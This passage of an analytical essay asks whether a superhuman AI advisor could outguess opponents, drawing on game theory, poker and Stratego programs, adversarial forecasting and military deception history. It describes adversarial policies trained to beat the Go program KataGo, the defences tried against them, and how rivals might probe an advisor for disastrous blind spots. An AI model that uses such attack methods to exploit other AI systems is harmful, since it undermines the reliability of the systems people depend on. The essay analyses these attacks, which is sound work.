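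Real opponents also stray from the ideal mix. Suppose the attacker strikes the richer site half the time. A defender who keeps to the 3/4 mix still loses 3/4 on average, so the defender gains nothing from the attacker's mistake. A defender who always guards the richer site loses only 1/2 on average, but an attacker who notices the pattern can strike the poorer site every time and cause a loss of 1. Exploiting an opponent's habit therefore means giving up some protection, and the advisor has to judge whether the habit is real and how soon the opponent will drop it.

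### How well people randomize

If a player follows a minimax strategy over many rounds, every option the player uses should succeed equally often, since otherwise the player would gain by using the more successful option more often. Each choice should also be independent of the choices before it.

Students in laboratories generally show neither pattern. In an experiment that Barry O'Neill published in 1987, pairs of players each chose one of four cards in 105 consecutive rounds, with five cents at stake in each. The minimax strategy was to play the joker with probability 0.4 and each other card with probability 0.2. Mark Walker and John Wooders later tested experimental data of this kind and firmly rejected the hypotheses that players followed the ideal proportions and that their successive choices were independent. In a later study of tennis, Gauriot, Page and Wooders point out that the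 rules of such a game may be simple to understand even though it is much harder to play well.

A player's sequence of choices can be predictable even when the overall proportions are right. Suppose the attacker strikes repeatedly and hits the richer site a quarter of the time, as the theory recommends, but never twice in a row. After a strike on the richer site, the defender knows to guard the poorer one and loses nothing. After a strike on the poorer site, the chance that the richer one is next is 1/3, so the defender guards the richer site and expects to lose 2/3. The defender's average loss falls from 3/4 to 1/2. A clerk with a list of past attacks could have found this pattern, but a superhuman advisor would also find patterns that no clerk could see.

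Professional athletes randomize better than students, perhaps because they have practised one game for years and have a lot to lose. Walker and Wooders (2001) found that leading tennis players in championship matches won equally often when serving left and right, within the margin of error, but switched sides more often than random play would produce. The switching may not always be a mistake, because muscle memory can affect how well a server repeats a shot, and the best mix then depends on the previous serves. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that players taking penalty kicks in football were equally successful whichever side they chose, and that their choices did not depend on their earlier ones.

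Kovash and Levitt, in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, found systematic errors in two other sports, using data on more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too seldom, and both switched between options too often. By a rough estimate, correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more games in a 162-game season (about 1%), and a football team more than half a game in what was then a 16-game season (about 3%). A few hundred or even a few thousand penalty kicks would be too few to reveal errors this small, so the studies may conflict less than their titles suggest.

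A random device easily removes this weakness. The attacker can toss two coins and strike the richer site only if both come up heads. Studying the attacker's character or past choices then gives no clue to the next choice, and if the attacker uses a radioactive source instead of coins, nothing can reduce the uncertainty before the atoms decay. The attacker must follow the result, even if it is the same site three times in a row, and hide it until it is too late for the defender to respond. The tennis champion Pete Sampras tossed the ball to the same place before every serve so that receivers could not read the serve's direction from it.

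Randomizing is little help to a player who doesn't know what odds to give each option. In the example with two sites, one line of algebra is enough to find the odds. In poker or a war, nobody can work them out by hand, and a player who reasons better can have a large edge even though both players can randomize.

### Poker and Stratego

A commenter on *DeepMind on Stratego, an imperfect information game*, a LessWrong post, suggested a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, "nothing", which loses to the other three. An expert chooses at random among rock, paper and scissors. Against a novice who picks all four options equally often, the expert wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. An expert who chooses by rolling a die can break even on average against even a superhuman player, because the expert makes no mistakes to exploit. In games with hidden information,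 researchers can measure how many such mistakes the best humans still make.

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 120,000 hands of two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em poker against four leading professionals in January 2017. It won nearly $1.8 million in chips, an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand, was $100. Libratus used a method called counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays against itself, calculates after each practice hand how much better each alternative would have done (its "regret"), and then chooses the alternatives with the most regret more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of its strategies approaches a minimax strategy.

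Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus (2019), played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals. It won about 0.048 big blinds per hand, and the standard error was 0.025 even after the researchers used a statistical technique to remove much of the luck. Von Neumann's theorem covers only two players, so no theory guaranteed that Pluribus would do well against five opponents.

In the board game Stratego, each player commands 40 pieces whose identities the other cannot see. Google DeepMind's DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games against people in 2022, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*. A later program, Ataraxos, is much stronger. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, call its level of play "vastly superhuman".

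Ataraxos, the Stratego-playing AI, learned by playing against itself, and its developers rewarded variety so that it would not settle on one opening set-up too early. Before each move, it estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces might be and searches ahead from the most plausible arrangements. Bluffing is difficult because the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) quotes a researcher as saying, "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it".

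In July 2025, the Stratego program Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. Niemeijer knew that the program's strategy was fixed, so he could look for weaknesses without worrying that it would adapt. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) adds that the match lasted three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to study between games. It also reports that Ataraxos won 39 games and lost 2 against leading players at the world championship.

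A minimax player can expect at least half the points against any opponent if the players take turns moving first. Niemeijer, the best human player, scored 15%, counting draws as half. His play was therefore far from minimax, and hidden information did not keep him from losing heavily.

The gap is narrower in some games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained to play Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. The program beat one of the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18, so the second player won 36% of their games. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) reports superhuman play in Fog of War chess, which hides part of the opponent's position.

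These edges exist only because the opponents have no such program. Two players with copies of Ataraxos would break even on average, and copies are cheap. Infobae reports that training the program cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash at current prices. The researchers hope that similar methods will help in business negotiations, cybersecurity and military planning. But Stratego has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. A ministry planning for a war has no simulator it can trust in the same way, and its advisor would have to estimate the payoffs and what options each side has.

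### Superhuman Go programs that lost

Programs for the board game Go surpassed all human players in the 2010s, yet much weaker opponents can beat them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, describes opponents trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They won more than 97% of games against KataGo when it was searching deeply enough to be superhuman. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. These opponents lose to human amateurs, but they beat KataGo by steering the game into an unusual kind of position that it badly misjudges. Human experts have learned to do the same.

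In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences. All three worked well against the original attack, though the redesigned program still lost 2.5% of games to it. The researchers then trained new opponents against each defended program. The table shows how often the new opponents won when the program considered about 65,000 positions before each move, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman.

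| Defence | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding examples of the losing positions to KataGo's training | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo trained against each other in turn | 42% |
| Rebuilding the program on a different type of neural network | 78% |

The defences had some effect. Against the program that had gone through nine rounds, another new opponent won 81% of games when the program searched only briefly, but 4% when it searched eight times as long. That opponent needed less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program it attacked. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes few resources, but that an attacker that can keep adapting still succeeds. Most of the new attacks were variations on the first one, which a human novice can learn to avoid in a short lesson.

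KataGo's training made it extremely strong against opponents like itself, but a minimax strategy has to hold up against every opponent, and average strength does not ensure this. The Stratego result therefore does not prove that Ataraxos plays close to minimax. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness, while the Go attackers trained over huge numbers of games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods like the one behind DeepNash might find and remove such weaknesses automatically, but did not test this.

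An advisor could have similar blind spots. A rival who had a copy of it, or could send it unlimited questions, might search for situations in which its advice is disastrous. Rivals seldom get this chance in a war or a merger, where each attempt takes a lot of resources and nobody can replay it. They would get it more easily if the advisor were sold to the public. Its owner could make such an attack harder by restricting access or changing the advisor often.

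### Forecasting against an adversary

Opponents can also deliberately make forecasts wrong. Suppose an advisor forecasts every day whether a rival will send ships through a strait, and the rival has worked out the advisor's method. If the method is deterministic, so that the same information always produces the same forecast, the rival can compute each forecast in advance. It then sends ships whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps them in port otherwise, so the ships always sail when the advisor says 30% and never when it says 70%. Oakes proved in 1985 that every deterministic forecaster, however intelligent, fails to be calibrated on some sequence of events, and the statistician A. P. Dawid discussed the same problem that year.

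Randomizing also helps the forecaster. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) credits Foster and Vohra with showing that a forecaster who draws each forecast at random can be calibrated on any sequence. The rival may know the method and all past forecasts, but must act without knowing the latest draw. In the cases Perdomo studied, by contrast, people react to a forecast after seeing it.

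*Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), by the game theorist Sergiu Hart, derives the result from the minimax theorem. Imagine a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who controls the weather:

1. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including any random choices in it, the forecaster could announce the true probability of rain each day and be calibrated.
2. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use.
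3. With a finite number of days and a finite list of permitted forecasts, this is a finite zero-sum game, and the minimax theorem applies.
4. By that theorem, the forecaster does just as well by committing first. A single randomized method must therefore be calibrated against every rainmaker.

Hart also shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of at most a tenth, and a million days for a hundredth.

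The guarantee is much less useful than it seems, because a calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative, like the one who gives the town's average chance of rain every morning. Foster and Vohra's forecaster achieves calibration without any knowledge of ships or weather. Against the rival in the strait, a calibrated advisor would end up announcing probabilities close to 50%, and the navy would learn nothing about when to patrol. An advisor's calibration is therefore no evidence that it can outguess an opponent.

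### When randomizing is impossible or costs too much

Many important decisions give an opponent no good way to randomize. A government can toss a coin to decide which border to attack, but moving 100,000 soldiers there takes weeks, and satellites can watch them go. Suppose the defender in the first example can identify the target in time on a share s of occasions, whichever site it is. The expected loss falls to

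(1 − s) × 3/4

If the advisor recognizes the preparations a third of the time, the loss is 1/2 instead of 3/4. The advisor only has to interpret what happens after the coin lands, so it does not need to predict the coin. Small, fast attacks leave much less to interpret, and decoys can make even large attacks harder to recognize.

A navy can vary its patrols from day to day, but a dam, a port or a chip factory stays in one place, so an attacker with an advisor can spend years looking for the best way to damage it. The owner can randomize guards and inspections, but the asset itself remains highly predictable.

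One-off commitments raise a different problem, because the loss of 3/4 is an average over outcomes of 0, 1 and 3, and a state that loses its capital cannot play again. A cautious defender might always guard the richer site, which caps the loss at 1. An attacker who foresees this takes the poorer site every time, so the average loss rises from 3/4 to 1. The defender knowingly accepts this increase to rule out a loss of 3. An advisor could often predict such choices, because the fear of disaster makes people choose the same way each time.

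Coalitions find it especially hard to act at random. Allies want to know what they are agreeing to, parliaments debate before they vote, and a minister would struggle to justify to voters losing a city because of a coin toss. These discussions also give observers many chances to learn what was decided. A dictator who decides alone can be less predictable than an alliance of thirty democracies, at least in the place and timing of attacks.

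Randomizing also does more harm when some options are better than others whatever the opponent does. A carmaker could choose its next model at random to keep a competitor guessing, but it would sometimes build a car that few people want. Most firms accept some predictability instead, so an advisor may be more useful for forecasting a competitor's product line than its next bid in a sealed auction.

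### When more information hurts

In a two-player zero-sum game, extra information that is true and free can't lower the payoff a player can guarantee. The player can ignore it and keep using the old mix, which guarantees the old value whether or not the opponent knows about the information. In the two-site example, a defender with a perfect spy loses nothing, and one with a useless spy still has an expected loss of 3/4. Washburn's rule that free information never harms a single decision maker therefore also holds for players in these games.

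It does not extend to games in which both players can gain. Suppose someone wants to sell a used car that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good car is worth $10,000 to the seller and $12,000 to the buyer. A bad one is worth nothing to the seller and $2,000 to the buyer, who can use it for parts. If neither knows which it is, the car is worth $5,000 on average to the seller and $7,000 to the buyer, so they can trade at $6,000 and each gain $1,000 on average.

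Now the seller consults an advisor that can tell good cars from bad, and the buyer knows this. At any price below $10,000, the seller would sell only a bad car, so the buyer will pay no more than $2,000. At $10,000 or above, the seller would sell either kind, but the average car is worth only $7,000 to the buyer, so good cars never sell. If bad cars sell for $1,000, the seller gains $1,000 half the time and nothing otherwise. The average gain is $500, half what it was without the advisor.

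The advisor harms the seller because the buyer knows about it. If the seller could keep the advisor secret, the buyer would still offer $6,000, and the seller would keep the good cars and sell the bad ones, for an average gain of $3,000. Likewise, people may refuse to trade, bet or sign agreements with a user who is known to have superhuman advice, because they assume that any offer the user makes would be bad for them.

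## Denial and deception against a superior analyst

An opponent can also interfere with the information the advisor reasons from. Denial means keeping true information from an observer, and deception means giving the observer false or misleading information. A general who moves tanks only at night and keeps them under nets by day is practising denial. If he also parks inflatable tanks in a field a hundred kilometres away, he is practising deception. The two usually go together, because inflatable tanks won't mislead an observer who can see the real ones.

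Barton Whaley argued in a 1973 book on Hitler's surprise attack on the Soviet Union that a deceiver should aim to make the victim certain, decisive and wrong. On his account, the Germans led Stalin to expect an ultimatum before any attack. Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig later contrasted this with ambiguity-increasing deception, in which the deceiver creates so many plausible possibilities that the victim cannot tell which to prepare for. A superior analyst can defend well against the first method but much less well against the second.

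### What decoys do to evidence

Evidence changes a belief according to how much more likely it is if the belief is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose an analyst gives a 50% chance that a rival will attack from a certain port, so the odds are 1 to 1. A satellite photograph then shows the harbour full of landing craft. If the chance of such a photograph is 90% when the rival plans an attack and 10% when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds become 9 to 1, and the probability rises to 90%.

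Now suppose the rival fills the harbour with decoys that look exactly like landing craft from above whenever it plans no attack. The photograph is then equally likely whether or not an attack is planned, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. A more intelligent analyst can't do better, because the photograph looks the same in both cases. Denial can have the same effect. If the rival hides real landing craft so well that the satellite sees them only 10% of the time, the ratio is again 1.

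Decoys used only some of the time remove part of the information.

| How often the rival uses decoys when it plans no attack | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an attack after the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 | 90% |
| A quarter of the time | 3 | 75% |
| Half of the time | 1.8 | 64% |
| Always | 1 | 50% |

These figures assume that the analyst knows the rival's habits. An analyst who thinks the rival never uses decoys, when it always does, will say 90% where the evidence supports only 50%. Deception that aims to create one false belief depends on mistakes of this kind, so an advisor that judged correctly how often and how well its rivals lie would stay calibrated. But a rival can create ambiguity even when the advisor makes no mistake. The advisor in the bottom row of the table is calibrated and has reasoned perfectly, yet it has learned nothing from the photograph.

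An independent channel can restore the information that the decoys removed from the photograph. Suppose a radar gives a positive reading 90% of the time when the harbour holds real landing craft, and 10% of the time when it holds rubber decoys or nothing. A positive reading then raises the analyst's probability that real craft are present from 50% to 90%, even though the photograph is worthless, and a negative reading lowers it to 10%. If nobody has tampered with either channel, positive readings from both give odds of 81 to 1, or about 99%.

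Governments already rely on checking one kind of sensor against another. In KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear…*, a 2023 radio interview, RAND policy researcher Edward Geist was asked whether a third party could use AI to convince the United States and Russia that each was attacking the other. He said this remains difficult for now, partly because of how the two countries confirm that an attack is under way. The United States looks for agreement between satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles, so a forger would have to fool both.

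### Three surprises

On 11 May 1998 India exploded three nuclear devices under the desert at Pokhran, and the American government learned of it from the Indian prime minister's announcement. American satellites had photographed preparations at the same site in 1995. The American ambassador showed Indian officials the evidence, and India held off testing, but its engineers learned from it what the satellites could see. In 1998 they worked mostly at night, put vehicles back in their usual places by morning and covered cables with sand and plants, and visiting scientists wore army uniforms.

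Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, criticized both the collection and the analysis of intelligence. The party that had just come to power had said in its manifesto that it would exercise the option to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal, but American analysts expected it to hold back as earlier governments had. A better analyst could have taken the manifesto seriously, put a high probability on a test within a year or so, and asked for more frequent photographs of the one place where India had tested before. It could hardly have worked out the date from photographs of a desert site that had been tidied to hide the preparations.

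The data were much better in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence still rated war as unlikely the day before. Egypt had called up and released reservists about twenty times that year, so the final call-up looked like another exercise. Israeli analysts also believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, a theory known in Israel as "the concept".

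A better analyst might have reasoned as follows, using invented numbers. After twenty call-ups without a war, the odds that the next one meant war might be 1 to 20, or about 5%. Then the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. If that was twenty times as likely before a war as before an exercise, the odds became even. King Hussein of Jordan had also warned the Israeli prime minister in person. If his warning was only three times as likely before a war as before an exercise, the probability rose to 75%, which is ample reason for Israel to call up its reserves.

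The calculation benefits from hindsight, but at least one person reached the same conclusion at the time. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer, wrote two reports in the week before the attack arguing that the exercise was a cover for war, and his superior did not pass them on. The Agranat Commission, which investigated for the Israeli government, found that military intelligence had received plenty of warnings but clung to its theory. An advisor without that attachment would probably have foreseen the war if it had received the reports.

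Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies persuaded German commanders that the main invasion would come further east, at the Pas-de-Calais. They invented an army group in south-east England under a famous general, George Patton, and supplied it with dummy landing craft and fake radio traffic. Juan Pujol García, the agent in Britain whom the Germans trusted most, was working for the British. He attributed his reports to more than two dozen fictitious sub-agents.

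Suppose five agents each send a report with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reports are independent, together they turn even odds into 243 to 1. If one person wrote all five, they may deserve no more weight than a single report, which would give 3 to 1. If that person works for the enemy, they are worth nothing. The Germans had few ways to find out which case applied, because the British controlled practically every German agent in the country and German aircraft could seldom photograph the English coast. The Allies were reading enciphered German messages and could see which lies had worked.

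A better analyst with the same reports might have noticed that most of the evidence for Patton's army group came through channels the British could control. That would have been a reason to give Calais less weight, but it would not have pointed to Normandy. The analyst's best advice might have been to risk more reconnaissance flights and keep reserves where they could reach either coast. After 6 June, the scale of the landings was strong evidence that Normandy was the main invasion, and a better analyst should have stopped waiting for a second one much sooner than the German command did.

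### Feints against a rational opponent

German commanders had a reason to defend Calais even if they suspected a trick, because an unopposed landing there would have hurt them more than one at Normandy. The economist Vincent Crawford built this into a model of the Normandy deception in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003). The model starts from a game like the earlier one with a guard and two sites. The attacker gains *a* (1.4 in Crawford's example) by striking an undefended Calais, 1 by striking an undefended Normandy, and nothing by striking a defended site. Before either side chooses, the attacker can send a free message, such as a show of preparations against Calais.

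If both sides are fully rational and know it, the message is useless. The attacker would lie to a defender who believed it and tell the truth to one who assumed the opposite. The defender therefore ignores it, and both sides play their minimax mixed strategies. The attacker strikes Calais with probability 1/(1 + a), or 42%, and gains a/(1 + a), or 0.58, on average.

To explain why people lie anyway, Crawford supposes that many people follow simpler rules. Some attackers always tell the truth and others always lie. Some defenders believe any message and others assume its opposite. Sophisticated players on each side know how common these types are and choose their best response. In the model, all the simpler attackers head for Calais, whatever they claim.

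Suppose that 60% of attackers are liars, 20% are truth-tellers and 20% are sophisticated, while 30% of defenders are believers, 10% assume the opposite and 60% are sophisticated. These invented proportions satisfy the model's conditions for a feint at Calais. A sophisticated defender who sees preparations against Calais reasons as follows:

1. Liars would have pretended to prepare against Normandy, so this attacker is either a truth-teller bound for Calais or a sophisticated attacker bound for Normandy.
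2. The two are equally common, so each destination has a probability of 50%.
3. Defending Normandy risks an expected loss of 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, while defending Calais risks 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
4. The defender therefore guards Calais.

The sophisticated attacker lands in Normandy and succeeds against every defender except the 10% who assumed the opposite, for an average gain of 0.9. The sophisticated defender has no false beliefs but still loses, because defending Normandy and being attacked elsewhere would have been worse. An advisor with perfect judgement would therefore have recommended the same choice.

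If believers were much more common, the sophisticated attacker would do the reverse, threatening Normandy and striking Calais. If sophisticated players are common on both sides, both sides randomize again in equilibrium, and everyone's average payoff returns to the 0.58 of the ordinary game. In this model, lies that carry no penalty bring an extra gain only while enough people on either side reason badly.

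Hendricks and McAfee studied feints that have to involve real forces. In their model, as Crawford describes it, an attacker divides a fixed force between two places and strikes one of them. The defender sees a noisy signal of the division. Both sides are fully rational, yet every equilibrium involves some feinting, and some of it works. When the signal is poor, the attacker puts most of the force in one randomly chosen place, and the defender sends everything to whichever place now seems the more likely target. When the signal is better, the attacker varies both the division and the target so that the signal reveals nothing, and sometimes strikes where the smaller force is.

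Surprisingly, they found that reducing the noise hurts the attacker when the signal is poor but helps the attacker once the signal is fairly good. Perhaps a sharper sensor also registers a feint more reliably, so a smaller feint is enough. In a zero-sum game, free, true information can't lower what a player can guarantee if the new signal includes everything in the old one. But a sensor with less noise can still reveal less about some ways of dividing a force, so the result is consistent with that rule. A defence ministry that bought better sensors on its advisor's recommendation would have to consider how its opponents might exploit them.

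Crawford doubts that this model explains Normandy. The deception took far fewer resources than moving real armies, the two landing sites differed, and commanders facing a one-off invasion could hardly have known the finely balanced probabilities that the equilibrium requires.

### Fog of war machines

American officers have repeatedly expected computers to make surprise obsolete. In 1996 the air force's chief of staff predicted that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find and target anything that moves on the surface of the earth, according to Lin's *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025). That period has ended, and armies are still able to hide. Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), a book on AI and nuclear strategy, argues that the failure to find them is not temporary and that AI may help those who hide more than those who search.

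Lin, who reviewed the book, gives two reasons. First, data can be false. Analysts need a theory about which reports to ignore, and they can't get one from the reports alone, since any data about a source's reliability may be unreliable too. Second, combining reports from many sensors into one picture can take an impossible amount of computing. Geist connected the two in the radio interview, saying that a bigger computer cannot make up for knowledge you don't have.

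Suppose sensors detect 40 objects, each of which may be a missile launcher or a decoy. There are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, and ten more objects multiply that number by 1,024. If the analyst can judge each object separately, 40 judgements are enough. The problem becomes hard when the judgements depend on one another, for instance because a blip on one sensor could be any of several shapes on another. Computer scientists call the general problem NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time, and most suspect that none exists.

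Lin qualifies this argument in two ways. The result concerns the worst cases, which a commander may never meet. Approximate answers are also often much easier to compute and good enough to act on. His first point is weaker against an opponent who deliberately creates hard cases, but roads, fuel and the number of vehicles limit what the opponent can arrange. The NP-hardness result also doesn't show that people are close to the best performance possible, so an advisor might still do much better than they do.

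Geist argues more specifically that AI favours the hider. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) describe automated planners that they call "fog of war machines". The hider can model its own forces in detail, while the searcher must learn about them from noisy and possibly false data. Lin adds that a state can test its countermeasures against simulated attacks on its own systems, which its rival knows less well. Generative AI can also convincingly imitate the sensor data that a real weapon produces. Detecting the fakes requires genuine examples for comparison. The hider can keep these scarce, or add artificial quirks to its real radio traffic so that real and fake signals look alike.

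Geist and Blumenthal also offer an explanation for why deception does not already dominate warfare. Planners have usually improvised it, and commanders have disliked spending resources on a trick that is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it. AI could make the planning systematic, but it would not make deception less risky unless it could also predict whether the enemy would believe the trick.

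Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, explains an idea Geist calls engineered multistability. The hider makes every sensor reading fit several reasonable interpretations, none of which the searcher can confirm or rule out. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratios stay close to 1. An appendix to the book gives a Bayesian account of camouflage, concealment and deception. In the "deception-dominant world" Geist expects, states protect their arsenals mainly by impairing their opponents' view of them.

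*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report that Geist co-wrote, examines how AI might affect hiding and finding, among other contests, and suggests that the American military use AI for deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report's fog of war machine would direct swarms of decoys, time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, generate false radio traffic and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion. The report states that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have, which is consistent with RAND's 2025 work on the limits of superintelligent computers.

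Geist's conclusion seems most secure for nuclear forces, because a disarming first strike has to find nearly everything. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of locating each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and on average five survive. But the errors may not be independent. An advisor that discovered a detectable sign shared by every submarine in a fleet might find them all at once. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry that superintelligent AI could make disarming strikes possible. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasts their view with Geist's and concludes that the effect will depend on the technology and the circumstances.

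In a conventional battle, locating 95% of the enemy's launchers would be an enormous advantage. The argument that nuclear arsenals would remain secure is therefore much weaker when applied to an army in the field.

### Why large lies are hard to maintain

According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021), machine learning is already better and much faster than people at finding objects in a cluttered background, but it is easy to fool. An advisor that could reason about what it sees might be harder to fool, because it could check whether a supposed missile unit behaves like one over time.

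A decoy launcher has to look right to cameras, radar and heat sensors. A fake missile unit also needs tyre tracks, fuel deliveries, radio traffic and soldiers who go home on leave. If each independent check has a 10% chance of exposing the lie, the lie has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of surviving 20 checks and about a 0.5% chance of surviving 50. A trick that has to work for one week before an invasion faces far fewer checks than a lie about a weapons programme that has to hold up for ten years.

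Large programmes also leave traces that are hard to remove. Extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect at a distance. Even successful denial can leave a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The absence of papers was informative because he knew how many to expect. An advisor that knew what normal activity looked like in thousands of fields could watch for many such gaps.

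*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) notes that generated pictures of military vehicles often contain errors, such as the wrong number of axles or a launcher out of proportion to its truck. Methods that start from the outlines of a real image reduce these errors, and researchers have used map data in a similar way to generate satellite images of Scotland. As the obvious errors disappear, analysts will be better able to detect fakes by checking evidence outside the picture, such as whether a road could bear the vehicle's weight or whether another satellite detected it the same day.

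*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese forces are learning to deceive an opponent's AI by changing how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, feeding false data into the opponent's systems and overloading its computers with noise. Altering what several sensors detect at once is the right response to an analyst who compares them, but it takes more effort than fooling a camera alone, and the analyst may have a source of data the deceiver doesn't know about.

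### The cost of a decoy and the cost of a check

Whether a rival can keep something hidden depends largely on how the cost of a decoy compares with the cost of the check that would expose it. Suppose the rival hides one real launcher among n decoys, each decoy costs d, and each check costs c and always distinguishes the real launcher from a fake. A searcher who checks the objects in random order needs (n + 2)/2 checks on average to find the real one. Each additional decoy therefore costs the rival d and the searcher an average of c/2. On cost alone, the rival gains from adding decoys whenever d is less than half of c.

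The war in Ukraine shows how much the cost of checking for decoys varies. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported, citing Ukrainian officials, that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russia was in effect checking the targets by destroying them, with missiles that cost far more than the decoys. If a small drone had flown over first and spotted the fake, the check would have cost almost nothing. Russia has also used decoys against Ukrainian air defences, sending cheap unarmed drones among the armed ones. These decoys succeed if the defenders fire an expensive missile at each. Ukraine has since turned to interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars, which makes each mistake less expensive.

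New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a study of lessons from Ukraine, discusses AI, drones, commercial sensors and additive manufacturing (3D printing). 3D printing can make decoys cheaper, while commercial satellites and small drones can make it cheaper to check for them. New America also considers it almost certain that Russia's exchanges of military experience with Iran, China and North Korea cover deception.

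A synthetic image costs even less than a plywood launcher, and an opponent can produce thousands. But these images only fool observers who accept images from sources the opponent can reach, such as social media. If the advisor's user relies on their own satellites and protects the data sent to the ground, the opponent has to go back to building objects that look real from orbit.

A better analyst can reduce the number of checks needed by getting more out of data the user already has. With 99 decoys and one real launcher, a random search takes 50.5 checks on average. If the analyst can rule out 90 of the decoys from existing photographs, perhaps because no fuel truck ever visited them, the average falls to 5.5. To bring the average back to 50.5, the hider would need about eleven times as many decoys of the same quality, or would have to send fuel trucks to all the existing ones.

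The advisor can't shorten the time its user's sensors need to reach a target. If a launcher moves every hour and the next satellite passes in three hours, even a perfect reading of the last photograph gives only the launcher's old position. But the user can keep checking a missile silo or an enrichment plant for years, because it doesn't move.

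## Acting well without long-range prediction

Many plans succeed even though nobody can foresee how events will unfold. A captain can't predict each wave on a long voyage, but reaches port by correcting the ship's course on the way. One LessWrong commenter similarly replied to Heninger that people with a trustworthy advisor would ask it how to solve their problems, and it would offer "plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things." On this view, the user needs a plan that works in most possible futures, and doesn't need to know which one will occur.

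### Keeping to the predictable parts

Skilled pinball players manage without long-range prediction by catching the ball and aiming for ramps. A good ramp scores points and returns the ball to the flippers, so the ball rarely ends up among the disks, where its motion is chaotic. Some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and Heninger guesses that designers added this feature to bring the chaos back.

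These players' scores depend mainly on how rarely they miss. Suppose each ramp shot succeeds and returns the ball with probability p. The average number of successful shots before the first miss is p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p is 99% and 999 when p is 99.9%. Missing a tenth as often therefore lets a player continue about ten times as long. By contrast, measuring the ball's position among the disks a million times more precisely extends the prediction by only nine bounces.

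Avoidance works only if there is a predictable route to something the user wants. A farmer can irrigate instead of relying on rain, but a foreign ministry can't choose to have only stable neighbours. An opponent who wants the user to fail can also do what the pinball designers did.

### Correcting at every step

Where the user can't avoid an unstable system, frequent corrections may keep it under control. Suppose a machine part drifts from its proper position, and any deviation doubles at each step. Let x be the deviation in millimetres, u the user's correction and w a random disturbance of up to 1 mm:

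x(next) = 2(x − u) + w

Without corrections, a deviation of 1 mm that doubles at each step would exceed a kilometre after 20 steps, even with no disturbances. If the user measures x at each step to within 1 mm and corrects by the measured amount, an error of at most 1 mm remains. That error doubles to at most 2 mm, and the disturbance adds at most 1 mm more, so the part stays within 3 mm of its proper position for as long as the user continues. Anyone can therefore predict where the corrected part will be at step 50, although nobody could predict where it would be by then without the corrections.

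The result depends heavily on how often the user corrects.

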